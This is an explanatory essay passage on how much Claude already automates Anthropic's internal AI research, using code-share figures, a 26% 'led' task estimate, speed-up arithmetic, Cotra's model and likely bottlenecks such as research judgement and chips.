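Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. In a post that Wiblin discusses, the company reported that Claude was writing 80% of the code its staff merged, a share that has since risen, and that each staff member was delivering eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. But writing code is only part of research, and it takes up less of the staff's day as Claude does more of it. More code can also mean longer programs, or programs that nobody would have bothered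 to write before.

In September Anthropic tried to measure how automated its own research was. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how people and models had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own.

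The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep, even if Claude rates itself generously. Any steady bias in the ratings should affect both months, so the change is easier to trust than either figure alone.

How much a company gains from this depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

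1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | How much faster that share goes | How much faster the whole job goes |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Takes no time at all | 1.35 times |
| 50% | Takes no time at all | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | Takes no time at all | 10 times |

If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however fast AI does the rest. This arithmetic is the basis for the claim that the weakest necessary skill limits the overall speed.

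Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic may be close to that figure already. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If better methods alone have doubled the overall pace, methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times allowing for doubts about METR's estimate. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which these matter equally:

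progress in methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much research work. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put it at 12 times.

A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the 26%. If even a tenth of the researchers' work had stayed at its old speed, the rest would have had to take no time. Yet people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August. Either working alongside Claude speeds people up enormously, or the true gain is smaller. METR's own range allows for a smaller gain. At its low end, where the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same reasoning gives a gain in research work of only about 2 to 2.5 times. Wiblin also points out that people in past studies tended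 to overestimate how much AI sped them up.

One of two good candidates for the weakest part of the process is judgement about which research to do. As judged by AI, Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where Anthropic's researchers thought in hindsight that they had gone in the wrong direction, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. On TASTE, the test of judging research proposals, newer models scored near chance. A laboratory can make up for mediocre judgement by trying more ideas, but if a model's ideas work one time in ten and an expert's one time in five, the model needs twice as many experiments for each success.

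The other candidate is chips, which experiments need. Cotra's formula lets extra research work make up for scarce computing power, so a shortage slows progress but doesn't stop it. If the two can't replace each other at all, extra research work is useless once every chip is busy. Wiblin offers some support for this worry by pointing out that Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without making progress radically faster. An AI researcher also told him that some jobs that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, yet the field as a whole still advanced at about the same rate.

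METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The weakest-skill argument also applies only to skills the job needs. Mona's trouble with tomatoes, for example, would not slow a research laboratory. Managers can also let their best people choose the direction and give Claude the rest, as they apparently do now. This can speed up research a good deal, but it can't produce the AI researcher the November forecasts describe, because the company would still badly need its people.

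If such an AI researcher does arrive, it would still have to produce a machine that can do everything else, which Lifland and colleagues expect to follow quickly. The founders expected something similar of chess, but a chess program could not help anybody build a program for law. An automated researcher could, by writing the practice tasks and checkers that developers now pay experts to prepare for law, accounting and every other trade. It could also look for a way to give models lasting memory. But it could not make slow feedback arrive sooner or recover records that nobody kept. To get past those limits, it would have to invent models that learn from a few slow, messy examples, as a new café manager does, but the speed-up that METR measured was on tasks with clear answers.
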